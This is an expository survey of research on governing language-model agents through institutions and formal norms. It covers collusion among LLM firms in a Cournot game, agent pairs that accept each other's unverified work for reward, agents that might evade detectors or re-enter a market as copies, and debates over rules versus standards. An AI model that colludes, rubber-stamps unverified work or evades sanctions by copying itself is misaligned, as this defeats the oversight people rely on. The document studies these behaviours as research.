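In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used a game from a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms make two products and each can produce up to 100 units per round. One firm can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. The agents running the firms can't communicate, but they see past quantities, prices and profits, and keep notes from round to round.

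The firms in the original game have a reason to collude, since dividing the market would earn each of them about $356 more per round than competing. A product's price is `100 − Q/2`, where Q is its total output. The benchmark for competition is the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own quantities. In that equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other, the price is $63.33, and each firm earns about $1,444 per round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800.

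Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the condition for deterrence as:

`p × S ≥ gain from colluding`

Here p is the probability that the evidence triggers a sanction, and S is the expected loss from it. A fine of 35% on a profit of $1,800 is $630, which deters collusion if detection is at least 57% likely. A fine of 100% deters it if detection is at least 20% likely. But a colluding firm collects its gain every round until it is fined. Five rounds without a fine bring in almost $1,800, far more than the lowest fine, so the speed of detection matters as much as its probability.

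The experiment compared three regimes. In the first, the agents maximised profit without governance. In the second, each prompt prohibited collusion, market division and output restriction, and warned that the agents' decisions might be monitored. The third was the enforced institution. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all models from 2025, each played against a copy of itself and against the other two, for 15 runs per pairing and 90 per regime.

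Each run received a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far firm specialisation and market concentration exceeded the competitive benchmark.

| | No governance | Prohibition in the prompt | Enforced institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion (tiers 3 and 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
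| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The institution lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. The prompt-only prohibition had no reliable effect. It lowered the mean tier for a pair of Grok agents from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for a pair of GPT-5 Mini agents from 2.93 to 3.60.

The institution acted against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 303 warnings and 427 fines in total, almost five fines per run. The threat of sanctions alone therefore did not produce the improvement. If the agents had worked out in advance that collusion would be unprofitable, fines would have been rare. The agents seem instead to have colluded, paid fines and then partly adjusted. The fines themselves may also account for part of the fall in profit.

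### What the tiers measure

The Oracle fines firms for concentration and specialisation, which the tiers also measure, and the notices advise firms to diversify. The experiment therefore shows that agents do less of what a visible detector penalises, which is useful but narrower than showing a reduction in collusion generally.

The difference matters because the tiers don't include prices. Lin and colleagues' agents often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. By the figures above, total output of each product would then be 85 and its price $57.50, which is lower than under competition, yet the run would still be classified as severe collusion. If both firms instead made 30 units of each product, the price would be $70 and each firm would earn $1,500, more than by competing. But neither firm would be specialised and the market would be evenly split, so the run would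 be in tier 0. The Oracle might detect the matching quantities and fine the firms, but the reported outcome would not reflect the collusion. The pooled results include profits but not prices.

The comparison with the prompt-only prohibition is also uneven, because the prohibition was one fixed text, whereas the institution's agents received a new notice each round with their status, penalties and specific advice. No regime had the notices without the fines, so their effects can't be separated. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also chose the fines and credits by screening candidate institutions in this game for their effect on severe collusion. They fixed the choice before collecting the reported runs, so the reported results don't include chance results from the screening, but the parameters may suit this market better than others.

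Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their test is narrow, with only two firms and no contracts, private information or chance of new competitors, and that agents might learn to stay just under fixed thresholds. They suggest that a graph could be reused for auctions or online forums if designers replaced the detectors. Nobody has shown this yet, and the detector is probably the hardest part to replace. Unlike Artikis's institution, the manifest doesn't let agents change the rules during a run. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues leave safe ways of updating an institution to future research.

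### Other attempts to stop collusion

No independent group seems to have rerun the experiment, but several have tested similar measures. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, had two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for 300 rounds and scored their final prices on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. With a prompt that stressed profitability, the index was 0.57. A warning in the prompt that the market was monitored lowered it to 0.24. A prompt-only measure did help here, although six of the seven runs stayed above the competitive price.

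A penalty brought the index down to 0.08. Each round, a program subtracted expected damages from a firm's profit, and the damages grew as the firm kept overcharging. Garra didn't tell the agents about the penalty, and their notes contain no clear sign that they recognised it. In the last 50 rounds, the penalty cost them less than 5% of their gross profit on average. Sanctions can therefore work on agents that don't know the rules, which is some evidence that the fines in the Cournot experiment had an effect apart from that of the notices. Garra's results come from one model and seven runs per condition.

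Models can respond differently to the same institution. Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, compared logging an agent's prices, asking it to revise a price once, and vetoing prices. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, and the request for a revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's below it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above the competitive level under all three. An institution tuned on one model may therefore need retuning for another.

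The strongest evidence against relying on penalties concerns collusion that has already formed. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studies pairs of agents that check each other's work on code. An agent may accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log. The logs never fit through the message channel, so the only correct verdict is to reject, but the reward favours accepting. Once a pair had twice accepted each other's work, Cahyono changed one condition and let the pair continue. The table shows how often both agents then accepted.

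| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 10-point penalty for each unverified acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Notice that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Rewards stopped and both memories erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty was as large as the reward for a correct verdict, so it cancelled the gain from accepting good work without making rejection more attractive. A heavier fine might have done more. But the agents kept accepting work after the reward stopped, so they were not simply responding to payoffs, which the deterrence condition assumes they do. When Cahyono let the complete logs through, the agents rejected nearly all the faulty work he had planted. A rule that nobody could follow had caused the collusion, and removing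 it worked better than punishing the agents.

Cahyono also replaced one agent of each pair with a fresh one. While the reward continued, the pair colluded again within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were fresh. This suggests a problem with suspensions, because a suspended firm that returns with its old notes may resume its old behaviour. The Cournot institution was in force from the first round, so that experiment didn't test whether it could break up an established cartel.

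*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the measures human regulators use against collusion: sanctions, leniency for firms that confess, monitoring, changes to the market, and governance measures such as rotating staff. The governance graph covers sanctions and monitoring. Its credits reward changed behaviour, but a firm gains nothing by reporting its partner.

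Changing the market may reduce collusion more than fines do. When Garra added a third seller whose random prices centred on the old competitive price, the two agents' prices fell below the new competitive benchmark. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that adding more competing language models broke up collusion, and that unequal patience cut the agents' markup over the competitive level from 22% to 10%. Two similar firms, as in the Cournot experiment, are therefore close to the easiest case for collusion. This makes the experiment a hard test of the institution, and many real markets may have less need for it.

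### Language models as authors of the specification

People wrote the institutions described so far. Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026), in *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, had language models write them in the Run-Time Event Calculus, a logic language for what happens over time. In this language, events start and end the periods during which a property has some value, and the value persists in between. For a committee that votes on motions, two of the rules are, in simplified notation:

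```
initiatedAt(voted(V, M) = aye, T) :-
    happensAt(vote(V, M, aye), T),
    holdsAt(status(M) = voting, T).

initiatedAt(voted(V, M) = null, T) :-
    happensAt(start(status(M) = null), T).
```

Under the first rule, the system records member V's "aye" on motion M only while voting is open. The second rule erases the vote when the motion's status is reset for a new round. An engine can run such a specification on a stream of messages and compute, at each moment, who has which powers, permissions and obligations, and who is under sanction.

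Kouvaras and colleagues tested how well GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 could write specifications for three protocols: buying and selling digital goods, committee voting, and a formal argument with a judge. The prompts explained the specification language with four worked examples from ship monitoring, two for each of its two ways of defining a property. They then listed the actions available to the agents and described each part of the institution in English. The hand-written specifications have 15, 15 and 24 rules, respectively. Kouvaras and colleagues compared the generated and hand-written versions on at least 100,000 simulated events per protocol. Claude's specifications gave the same results as the hand-written ones for trading and voting, and GPT-5's did so for the argument.

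The errors resemble those in translating laws and policies, but in an institution they can affect every later step. Gemini sometimes left out the second rule above, so old votes would carry over into the next round and could decide it. In the argument protocol, a concession takes effect if it is in order or if nobody objects. Claude sometimes turned "or" into "and", so a single objection could block a concession that was in order. GPT-5 and Gemini sometimes added the merchant's name to a customer's obligation to send a payment order. The obligation still began and ended at the right times, but the engine ran much more slowly because it had to check every pairing of customer and merchant.

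These results cover only the last step of writing an institution. People had already settled most questions of interpretation in the English descriptions, which specify when each property begins and ends, number the alternative conditions and include warnings to the model about terms defined later. The best model also varied by protocol, and Kouvaras and colleagues could identify it only by comparing the output with a hand-written specification, which users of the method would not have.

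### Teams of people and agents

An institution may also have human members. Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, imagine software teams in which a few people work with tens or hundreds of agents. They express agreements between members as commitments:

`C(x, y, r, u)`

In a commitment, x commits to y that if r holds, u will happen. For example, a testing agent commits to delivering test results when a coding agent submits a change. If the human team lead writes that she will review the change within 24 hours, a language model turns her message into a commitment to the coding agent. The system can derive the order of messages between members from such commitments, so nobody has to program each workflow.

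Each commitment also defines what counts as breaking it, and the designer can link a violation to a further commitment, such as passing the task to another reviewer. This works much like the ⊗ chains in defeasible deontic logic, and it suits human members because no gate can make a team lead review code on time. However, if the model translated "I'll try to look at it tomorrow" into a firm commitment and the team lead didn't review the code by then, the system would record a breach of a promise the team lead never made.

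Dam and colleagues put most of the enforcement inside the agents. A component called the normative reasoner checks an agent's goals, plans and actions against the norms and discards, for example, a plan that would write secret keys into the code. An agent built without this component would not be bound, so the design gives up the independence from agents' internals that AMELI and the governance graph aim for. The proposal is still mostly a plan. Dam and colleagues have implemented the core of the individual agents, but they have not yet built the normative reasoning for teams or studied how developers work with it.

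### Members that can be copied

All these institutions assume that each member remains one identifiable participant, but a program need not. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, propose describing every institution as a structured record with the same fields. These include the positions and who occupies them, rights and duties, how the institution allocates goods, who receives which information, deadlines, which facts persist, and how members settle payments. Designers could then see where two institutions differ and look for combinations that no human society has tried.

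Their demonstration concerns an agent that copies its planning skill. In a simulated market, 16 providers and 16 copies complete 64 route-planning tasks under three institutions:

| | New supplier | Licensed copy | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the copied skill | the copy | the original provider | the copy |
| Who must do the task | the copy | a temporary worker without an account | the original and its copies jointly |
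| Who receives the payment | the copy | the original provider | whichever of them did the task |
| Economic participants at the end | 40 | 24 | 40 |

The paths, results and completion times were identical under all three institutions, so no one could tell from a log of the agents' technical actions who owed what to whom. The simulation shows only that a program can run all three institutions. Every task succeeded, so there was no test of what happens when a joint duty fails. The simulation also doesn't show which institution is fairer or more efficient.

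The missing field is a practical problem for the governance graph. Warnings and fines belong to the firm that received them, so if that firm could enter the market again as a copy with a new name, the copy would start as Active, with a clean record and possibly with all the notes on how to divide the market. Idowu and colleagues count such changes of identity among the open problems in controlling collusion. A manifest for agents that can copy themselves would need a rule on whether a copy inherits the original's standing, and the Controller would need some way to recognise the copy.

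## Vague terms and exceptions nobody foresaw

If a suspended firm came back as a copy of itself, it would break no rule in the manifest, which was presumably written for two firms that would stay the same. People who think rules are too rigid for agents often have cases like this in mind, but they tend to group them with two easier problems.

Some terms are vague, such as "health reasons" in the airline's insurance rule, which may or may not include jet lag. Whether a customer has jet lag is a separate, factual question. Other rules are clear but have known exceptions, such as the invented exception for basic economy passengers whose flight the airline cancelled. The rule writer only has to write these exceptions down and rank them. The case of the copied firm is harder, because nobody imagined it and the wording of the rules may be perfectly clear.

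### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example of a vague term in a 1957 lecture at Harvard. A rule forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. It plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word must have some standard instances that nobody doubts, or people couldn't use it to express rules. He called these the "core of settled meaning", and the debatable cases around them the penumbra. In the penumbra, a judge has to consider what the rule ought to cover. If Hart is right, a formal norm could cover the core cases and people could decide the rest.

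The Harvard law professor Lon Fuller denied that words alone settle even the core cases. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagined residents who want to mount a truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park. The truck still runs perfectly, so it seems to be a vehicle, but whether the rule against vehicles keeps it out depends on the rule's purpose. On Fuller's view, people readily exclude an ordinary car only because they can see that it would defeat any likely purpose of the rule, such as quiet or safety.

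Fuller's other example is a rule against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but isn't asleep yet. Fuller suggests that a judge could free the passenger, fine the other man and still be faithful to the law. A program with the predicate asleep(x) would fine the passenger.

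Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, accepts the problem but rejects the theory of language behind it. He argues that the truck is a puzzle only because "vehicle" has a meaning apart from the rule's purpose, since nobody would be puzzled by a memorial bed of poppies. He also separates several difficulties that the debate treated as one. The table's last column adds what a program would do with each.

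| Difficulty | Example | What a formal norm returns |
|---|---|---|
| The term is vague throughout | driving must be "reasonable" and "prudent" | nothing, until someone judges the driving |
| Doubtful cases at a visible edge | lights on after dark, at dusk | an answer that depends on the programmer's cut-off |
| A clear term becomes doubtful | a goldfinch that explodes | whatever the old definition implies |
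| The words are clear and the result is bad | a surgeon who operates in the street despite a ban on drawing blood there | a clear answer that nobody wants |

The philosopher J. L. Austin imagined a bird that meets every test for being a goldfinch and then explodes, leaving nobody sure what to call it. This is an example of open texture in the original sense. Friedrich Waismann introduced the term in 1945 to mean "possible vagueness", as Thornton (2023) notes in *Closing In on Open Texture*. However precise a term is, an unexpected case can make it unclear whether the term applies.

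*The challenge of open-texture in law* (2024) describes a real case from Texas in which a woman 34 weeks pregnant drove in a lane reserved for cars with at least two people in them. She argued that her unborn child counted as the second person now that the US Supreme Court had overturned Roe v. Wade. Her argument put the meaning of "at least two people" in dispute, although a numerical condition like this had seemed to be the kind a program handles best.

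Schauer thinks people should sometimes follow a clearly worded rule even when the result is bad. Otherwise, judges, officials or police officers could change a rule whenever they think, perhaps wrongly, that they know better. This argument seems stronger for a language-model agent than for a judge, since anyone who can give the agent text can try to persuade it that the present case is special.

### How much of a law is vague

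Before anyone worried about agents, lawyers and programmers argued over whether a program could contain a law at all. In 1986, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London published the British Nationality Act of 1981 as a logic program. Under one provision, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a citizen if either parent was then a citizen or settled there. This goes into Prolog almost word for word. In simplified form:

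```
citizen(X) :- born_in_uk(X, T), after_commencement(T),
              parent(Y, X), citizen_or_settled(Y, T).
```

Other provisions depend on "good character" or on sufficient knowledge of English. The team suggested that the program could assume such conditions hold and state the assumption in its answer, for example by answering that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

Philip Leith objected that the program captured the text and not the law, which depends on how officials and judges interpret the text in particular cases. The objection is fair if the program is used to decide whether someone is of good character. It is much weaker for births, dates and parents, where the interpretation rarely differs from the text.

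Laws differ in how much of their wording is precise, like a date, and how much is vague, like "good character". *The challenge of open-texture in law* tried to measure this, using a broad definition of open texture that includes ambiguity, vagueness and contested concepts such as justice. Twenty law students worked in pairs on parts of four European texts: the EU's data protection regulation, its directive on data in law enforcement, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. The two students in each pair first worked alone, and they agreed poorly about which words were open-textured. The average kappa, a score on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.24. It rose to 0.70 after they saw each other's lists.

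Between 60% and 66% of the clauses contained at least one open-textured word, depending on which of two word lists the researchers used. In the data protection regulation, the share was 48% if both students had to flag a word independently and 75% if one was enough. The researchers picked texts that they expected to be full of such words, so we can infer little from the figures about tax tables or an airline's baggage rules. The method also finds only words that look doubtful on the page. It would probably have missed "at least two" in the Texas rule.

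Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues (*Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, 2025) propose using language models to search regulations for vague terms. That would help a company decide which clauses to leave out of its norm base, although searching the text can't find cases that nobody has thought of.

### The argument from open-endedness

The case against governing language-model agents with formal norms goes roughly as follows:

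1. An open-ended agent meets situations that nobody thought of when writing the norms.
2. Its actions have no fixed vocabulary, since it can write any message and run any script.
3. A formal norm takes account only of what its vocabulary names.
4. Some situations will therefore contain a fact that ought to change the verdict and that no norm in the norm base can register, so formal norms cannot govern such an agent.

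Premise 3 is true by construction. The airline's gate reads only the cabin, the flights and the customer's "yes", so it cannot take into account that a passenger wants to fly home because his father has just died.

Premise 1 is also true, but most new situations don't affect how the norm applies. Customers can want another flight for any number of reasons, and their tickets are still basic economy. A new situation is a problem only if it makes it unclear whether a predicate applies, or if applying the norm would defeat its purpose.

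How well Premise 2 holds depends on the agent. The airline's agent can change things only through six tools, each with named arguments. A coding agent that runs shell commands has no such list of tools, but developers can sometimes list the effects of its commands instead, as Tether's do. Nobody has a comparable list of the effects a message can have on its reader, so the premise is strongest for messages that agents write to people.

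Formal norms can be useful even when they have gaps or make mistakes. A tax code with loopholes still governs taxpayers, and a check on an agent's actions that is wrong in rare cases may prevent far more harm than it causes. The main weakness of a formal norm is that it gives no sign that a case is unusual. A park keeper enforcing a "no vehicles" rule will hesitate when an ambulance arrives, but a program will apply the rule to it exactly as it does to a delivery van.

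*Metis AI* (2026) has a more radical version, which concerns norms that do not settle how they apply to new cases. It draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that a rule can't determine a course of action, because any course of action can be made to accord with it. On this view, the continuing practice of a community fixes what a rule means in a new case. The paper also argues that AI needs workable definitions, and that contested concepts resist them. This applies even when little is at stake, as when someone has to decide whether a personal project has made the "reasonable progress" that a grant requires.

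But Schauer points out that such practices are shared conventions, stable enough for people to understand sentences they have never heard before. Umpires in baseball's two major leagues used to call strikes differently from the same rule book, yet within each league people could still tell who was following the rule. If Wittgenstein's remark were a reason against norms in Datalog, it would also be a reason against norms in English, including those in an agent's prompt. A Datalog program's definitions change to match the practice only when someone edits them. A language model has learned a great deal of ordinary usage, though not necessarily the usage of the company that deploys it.

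### A hospital asks for an allergy record

An invented case shows what the usual remedies can do. Suppose the airline has the norm "never send customer data outside the company". A passenger collapses after landing. A hospital writes to the airline's agent that she is unconscious and that the doctors need to know about any allergies. The airline has an allergy on file because she ordered a special meal. In defeasible deontic logic, the norm is:

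`r1: customerData, externalRecipient ⇒O ¬send`

The terms are clear in this case, since an allergy is customer data and the hospital is outside the company. The program proves that sending the record is forbidden, and the gate blocks the email. The airline would surely want the doctors to have the record, so this case is like the surgeon's. However, an impostor could also claim a medical emergency to get the record.

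The obvious repair is to add an exception:

```
r2: hospitalRequest, dangerToLife ⇒P send
r2 > r1
```

This works only from the next emergency on, because r2 isn't in the norm base on the day of the collapse and the logic can only weigh rules that someone has written. The next unforeseen case may be an embassy trying to identify accident victims.

*How Should AI Interpret Rules?* (Licato, 2021) describes a series of such repairs in a story about a robot that guards a park. Told that vehicles are forbidden, the robot snatches a child's toy car. The residents limit the rule to motorized vehicles, and the robot classifies a motorized wheelchair as a violation. They exempt vehicles that people need for mobility. The robot then bans a quiet electric motorcycle, although the residents had made the rule because of noise, and it blocks an ambulance. Finally, the residents set a noise limit and allow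 "reasonable exceptions" for ethical or emergency reasons.

The last repair replaces an unforeseen case with a vague term. The airline could do the same by allowing disclosures that are "necessary to protect life". This is still progress, because the airline can see the vague term in advance and decide who will judge it.

Another common remedy, blocking by default, would not change the outcome for the hospital. A default applies only where the rules give no answer, and r1 gives one. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) describes Catala, a programming language for statutes that returns one kind of error when two exceptions conflict and another when no rule covers the case. The allergy request would cause neither error. Blocking by default does protect the airline against actions that nobody listed, such as a new tool that exports files, and it is sensible wherever doing nothing is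 harmless. Here, doing nothing could kill the passenger, and Licato argues more generally that inaction is also a decision.

The airline could also narrow the agent's task. An agent that can only look up and change bookings can't send the record to anyone, and it meets fewer situations that its norms don't fit. This weakens the argument's first two premises, and it may explain part of the success of gates on the airline benchmark. But the hospital's message still arrives, and someone has to answer it. Narrowing the task also gives up some of the benefits of an open-ended agent.

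Passing the case to a person would probably work best. An employee can find the hospital's number independently, call the ward and read out one line of the record. But someone with the authority to do this must be on duty at night, and the case must reach them. If the gate forwards every refusal, the staff will mostly see customers who want to change basic economy flights, and they may stop reading carefully. If it forwards only doubtful cases, something has to detect the doubt, and for r1 there is none. Licato warns that an agent that can't interpret rules may fail to detect when a situation is unfamiliar.

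A language model can notice the emergency because the hospital's message is in plain English. It could alert an employee without having the power to release anything. An attacker who faked an emergency would waste the employee's time and might fool them, but couldn't get the record from the model alone.

Letting the model interpret the norm and act on its interpretation would be faster. But the model would have to lift a prohibition, whereas in Sapien the model's answers can only narrow what the policy allows. Without that safeguard, someone can get the record with a well-written lie. The airline can limit the damage with ordinary code that lets the model release only the allergy field, only to an address on an official list of hospitals, and only with a notice to the passenger. But a person again has to foresee each of these limits.

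### Language models as interpreters

How far a company can rely on a model's interpretation is partly an empirical matter. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) opens with a cautionary example in which GPT-4 ran an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. In the story, a couple wanted to go to the lobby, unaware that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. The model locked them in the lift for their own safety. It later decided that keeping them there was doing more harm than good and let them out.

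For their main experiment, He and colleagues turned 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude into rules about what a response must do. Five open models then judged whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. The models were split in more than half of the conversations on 20 of the 56 rules. They were split in more than 85% of the conversations on two rules, including one that a response must indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

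Unanimity among five judges is a demanding test. If each judge independently departed from the common answer 13% of the time, they would fail to be unanimous in about half of the cases (1 − 0.87⁵). The conversations were also a random sample, so many of them probably had little to do with the rule. It is hard to say, for example, whether a recipe indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit. The disagreement still matters in practice, because a company that replaces one judge model with another may change how its norms are applied, even if their wording stays the same.

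Courts reduce such disagreement with canons, which are conventions about how to read a text. He and colleagues wrote twelve reading strategies modelled on these. One is to read the rule narrowly, close to its words, and another is to read it broadly, in light of its purpose. Without instructions, all five models leaned towards the broad reading, which is closer to Fuller's view than to a literal one. On the five most disputed rules, judges who received no strategy disagreed the most or nearly the most. The number of strategies that helped varied by rule, from only a few to almost all. A company that uses a model to judge "health reasons" could therefore get more consistent answers by writing down how to read the phrase.

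They also had a model rewrite rules to reduce disagreement. In this test, a single judge model applied all twelve strategies, and the researchers measured the entropy of its verdicts, which is 0 when all readings agree and 1 when they split evenly:

| Original rule: a response must... | Revised rule: a response must... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.27 | 0.03 |
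| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property rights | not infringe upon them | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.41 | 0.03 |

Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet a duty to oppose torture has become a ban on promoting it, so a cooking recipe that never mentions torture now complies. At least some of the increased agreement among judges probably comes from rules that are easier to satisfy. He et al. acknowledge that consistent verdicts need not match what the rule's author intended. The models they used as judges date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models may agree more often.

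Human interpreters don't reliably agree either, even on technical words. *The open texture of 'algorithm' in legal language* (Baldini and De Benedetto, 2024) analyses a case in which the first-instance and appeal judges adopted contrasting notions of an algorithm. Courts do give reasons, though, and Licato thinks a rule-following AI should too. It would argue as lawyers do, from ordinary meaning, precedent, analogy, purpose or the author's intention. For the hospital's request, an argument from purpose favours disclosure, since the norm exists to protect customers. An argument from ordinary meaning opposes it, as does the worry that an exception for anyone who mentions an emergency would invite fraud.

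The agent should then act on the reading whose arguments are "minimally defeasible", meaning they leave opponents the least to attack. It would find these arguments through a process somewhat like a trial, in which each side makes its best case and answers the other's. Licato admits that this can't define a strong argument, because judging an attack already requires some idea of strength. If two readings rest on conflicting values, neither may win, and the agent would then choose the one that would best persuade the people it mainly answers to. If an airline counted only itself among those people, its agent wouldn't have to persuade the passenger.

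A reason given for one decision can be applied to the next case. The guard robot in the story classified a group of nearly identical mini-mopeds with confidence close to 50%. It banned those at 50.01% and ignored those at 49.99%, and nobody could justify the difference. If the robot had let one moped in because it was quiet, the owner of another quiet one could have appealed to that reason. Reasons in an audit record would likewise let a reviewer check whether the airline treated two hospitals alike. However, the reasons a model writes may not be what produced its decision. Licato is not too troubled by this, and compares it to a police officer who acts within the law for selfish motives.

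Formal logic can help weigh these arguments. *Deontic defeasible reasoning in legal interpretation* (Rotolo, Governatori and Sartor, 2015) treats "this text ought to be read in this way" as a claim that other arguments can support or attack. *Interpretation, Argumentation, and the Determinacy of Law* (Sartor, 2023) distinguishes readings that the available arguments necessarily support from those that are only defensible. A gate could act on a necessarily supported reading and send a merely defensible one to a person. Someone would still have to supply the arguments and say which kinds prevail.

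### Checking the argument instead of the answer

Even when a program cannot verify that an interpretation is right, it may be able to verify that the interpreter completed every step of the analysis. Heydari and Leowald propose this approach for legal AI. A language model translates the law into a formal language that extends Catala, and a small program called the kernel, which doesn't use a language model, checks the result. For calculations such as a filing deadline, the kernel can prove that the answer follows from the formalized rules. For open-textured questions, it checks only the structure of the analysis.

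Their example is the power of the US Congress to regulate activities that substantially affect commerce between the states. Courts consider five factors:

- whether the activity is economic;
- whether the statute ties the conduct to movement between states;
- whether Congress made findings about the effect on commerce;
- whether the causal link is too remote;
- whether the subject traditionally belongs to the states.

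For each factor, the model has to enter "supports", "opposes" or "neutral" and a written justification. The kernel rejects an analysis that skips a factor, takes them in the wrong order or draws a conclusion inconsistent with the entries. The kernel can't check whether the activity is economic.

Heydari and Leowald have not yet compared the design with systems that lack a verifier. One of their checks assumes that if an activity isn't economic, the other factors can't save the statute. In United States v. Morrison (2000), the Supreme Court declined to adopt a flat rule against adding up the effects of noneconomic activity, so the kernel would enforce a contestable reading of the case law.

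For the airline, such a kernel could enforce a checklist for disclosures that protect life. Before the record goes out, the model or an employee would have to state how they confirmed the hospital's identity, why the passenger can't consent, and which fields the doctors need. A checklist suits a vague term because the airline knows in advance which questions the term raises. If nobody had foreseen such an emergency, there would be no checklist when the first one happened, and the kernel would have nothing to check.

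Heydari and Leowald answer that precedent gradually closes such gaps, and they borrow the philosopher John Horty's account of how. Suppose a court decides that a moped is a vehicle under the park rule because the danger its speed poses to pedestrians outweighs its recreational use. This decision ranks danger above recreation, so later courts must also treat a fast motor scooter as a vehicle. A child's tricycle is not a vehicle, because only the recreational reason applies to it. An ambulance involves a reason that no court has weighed, so the next court may decide either way, and its decision will bind later ones.

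The airline could build up precedents in the same way. Suppose an employee releases the allergy record and notes that danger to life outweighed confidentiality once she had confirmed the hospital's number. Someone can turn this reason into r2, so that the next such request needs less judgement. Unlike a court, however, a company doesn't publish its reasons or have to follow its earlier decisions unless it adopts those practices. If two employees decided similar requests differently, the norm base would end up with two conflicting rules and no ranking between them.

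## Rules or standards for agents

The airline could avoid conflicting rules about medical emergencies by instead writing a policy that allows disclosures "necessary to protect life" and having an employee or a model judge each request. Legal theorists call such a norm a standard because its content is settled when someone applies it, whereas the content of a rule is fixed beforehand. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive reasonably is a standard.

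Rules can be written in English or in a formal language. "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" is a rule in English that a model can apply. A formal norm can also contain a standard, as when a program checks three grounds for cancelling a booking and a model judges whether the customer has a health reason. But a program can't apply a standard on its own, so a company can rely on programs alone only for norms it is willing to write as rules.

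### How each goes wrong

Rules tend to cover too much or too little. A speed limit of 55 is too strict on an empty road at noon and too lenient in fog. Standards avoid this because whoever applies them can consider anything relevant, but their results are hard to predict and they take a lot of effort to apply. If the airline allowed changes "for good reason", a passenger couldn't know in advance whether a wedding counts, and two employees might disagree about it. A passenger with a sad story could well change somebody's view of what a good reason is, whereas a rule based on cabin class depends on a database record that no message from a passenger can change.

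Rules can be unpredictable too, at least while someone is writing them. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) cites an experiment in which 52 programmers independently wrote code to enforce the same simple speed limits. Given the same real-world data, their programs differed significantly in the number and type of citations they issued. Each program would still apply the same criteria to every driver, whereas a standard can lead to a new disagreement about each driver.

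The law professor Louis Kaplow argues in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that how detailed a norm is and when it gets its content are separate questions. Simple rules cover too much, but a rule can have as many conditions as its author can work out. FORGE's version of the basic economy rule adds a condition about whether the flights change, which allows cabin upgrades, and it is still a rule. Conversely, a police officer who considers only a driver's speed applies the standard "drive reasonably" about as crudely as a speed limit.

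### Kaplow's calculation

Kaplow's argument is mainly about costs. A rule costs more to write, because someone has to work out the answers beforehand. A standard costs more to apply, because someone has to work out the answer in each case. Let W be the cost of writing the norm, c the cost of each decision and N the number of decisions. The rule is cheaper overall if:

`W_rule + N × c_rule < W_standard + N × c_standard`

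which, if the standard costs more per decision, is the same as:

`N > (W_rule − W_standard) / (c_standard − c_rule)`

Suppose the rule costs $10,000 to write and $1 per decision, while the standard costs $1,000 to write and $10 per decision. The rule then pays for itself after 9,000 / 9 = 1,000 decisions. A language model could make the standard cheaper to apply, the rule cheaper to write, or both:

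| | Writing the rule | Applying the rule | Writing the standard | Applying the standard | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | $10,000 | $1 | $1,000 | $10 | 1,000 decisions |
| Model applies the standard | $10,000 | $1 | $1,000 | $2 | 9,000 |
| Model drafts the rule | $2,000 | $1 | $1,000 | $10 | about 111 |
| Model does both | $2,000 | $1 | $1,000 | $2 | 1,000 |

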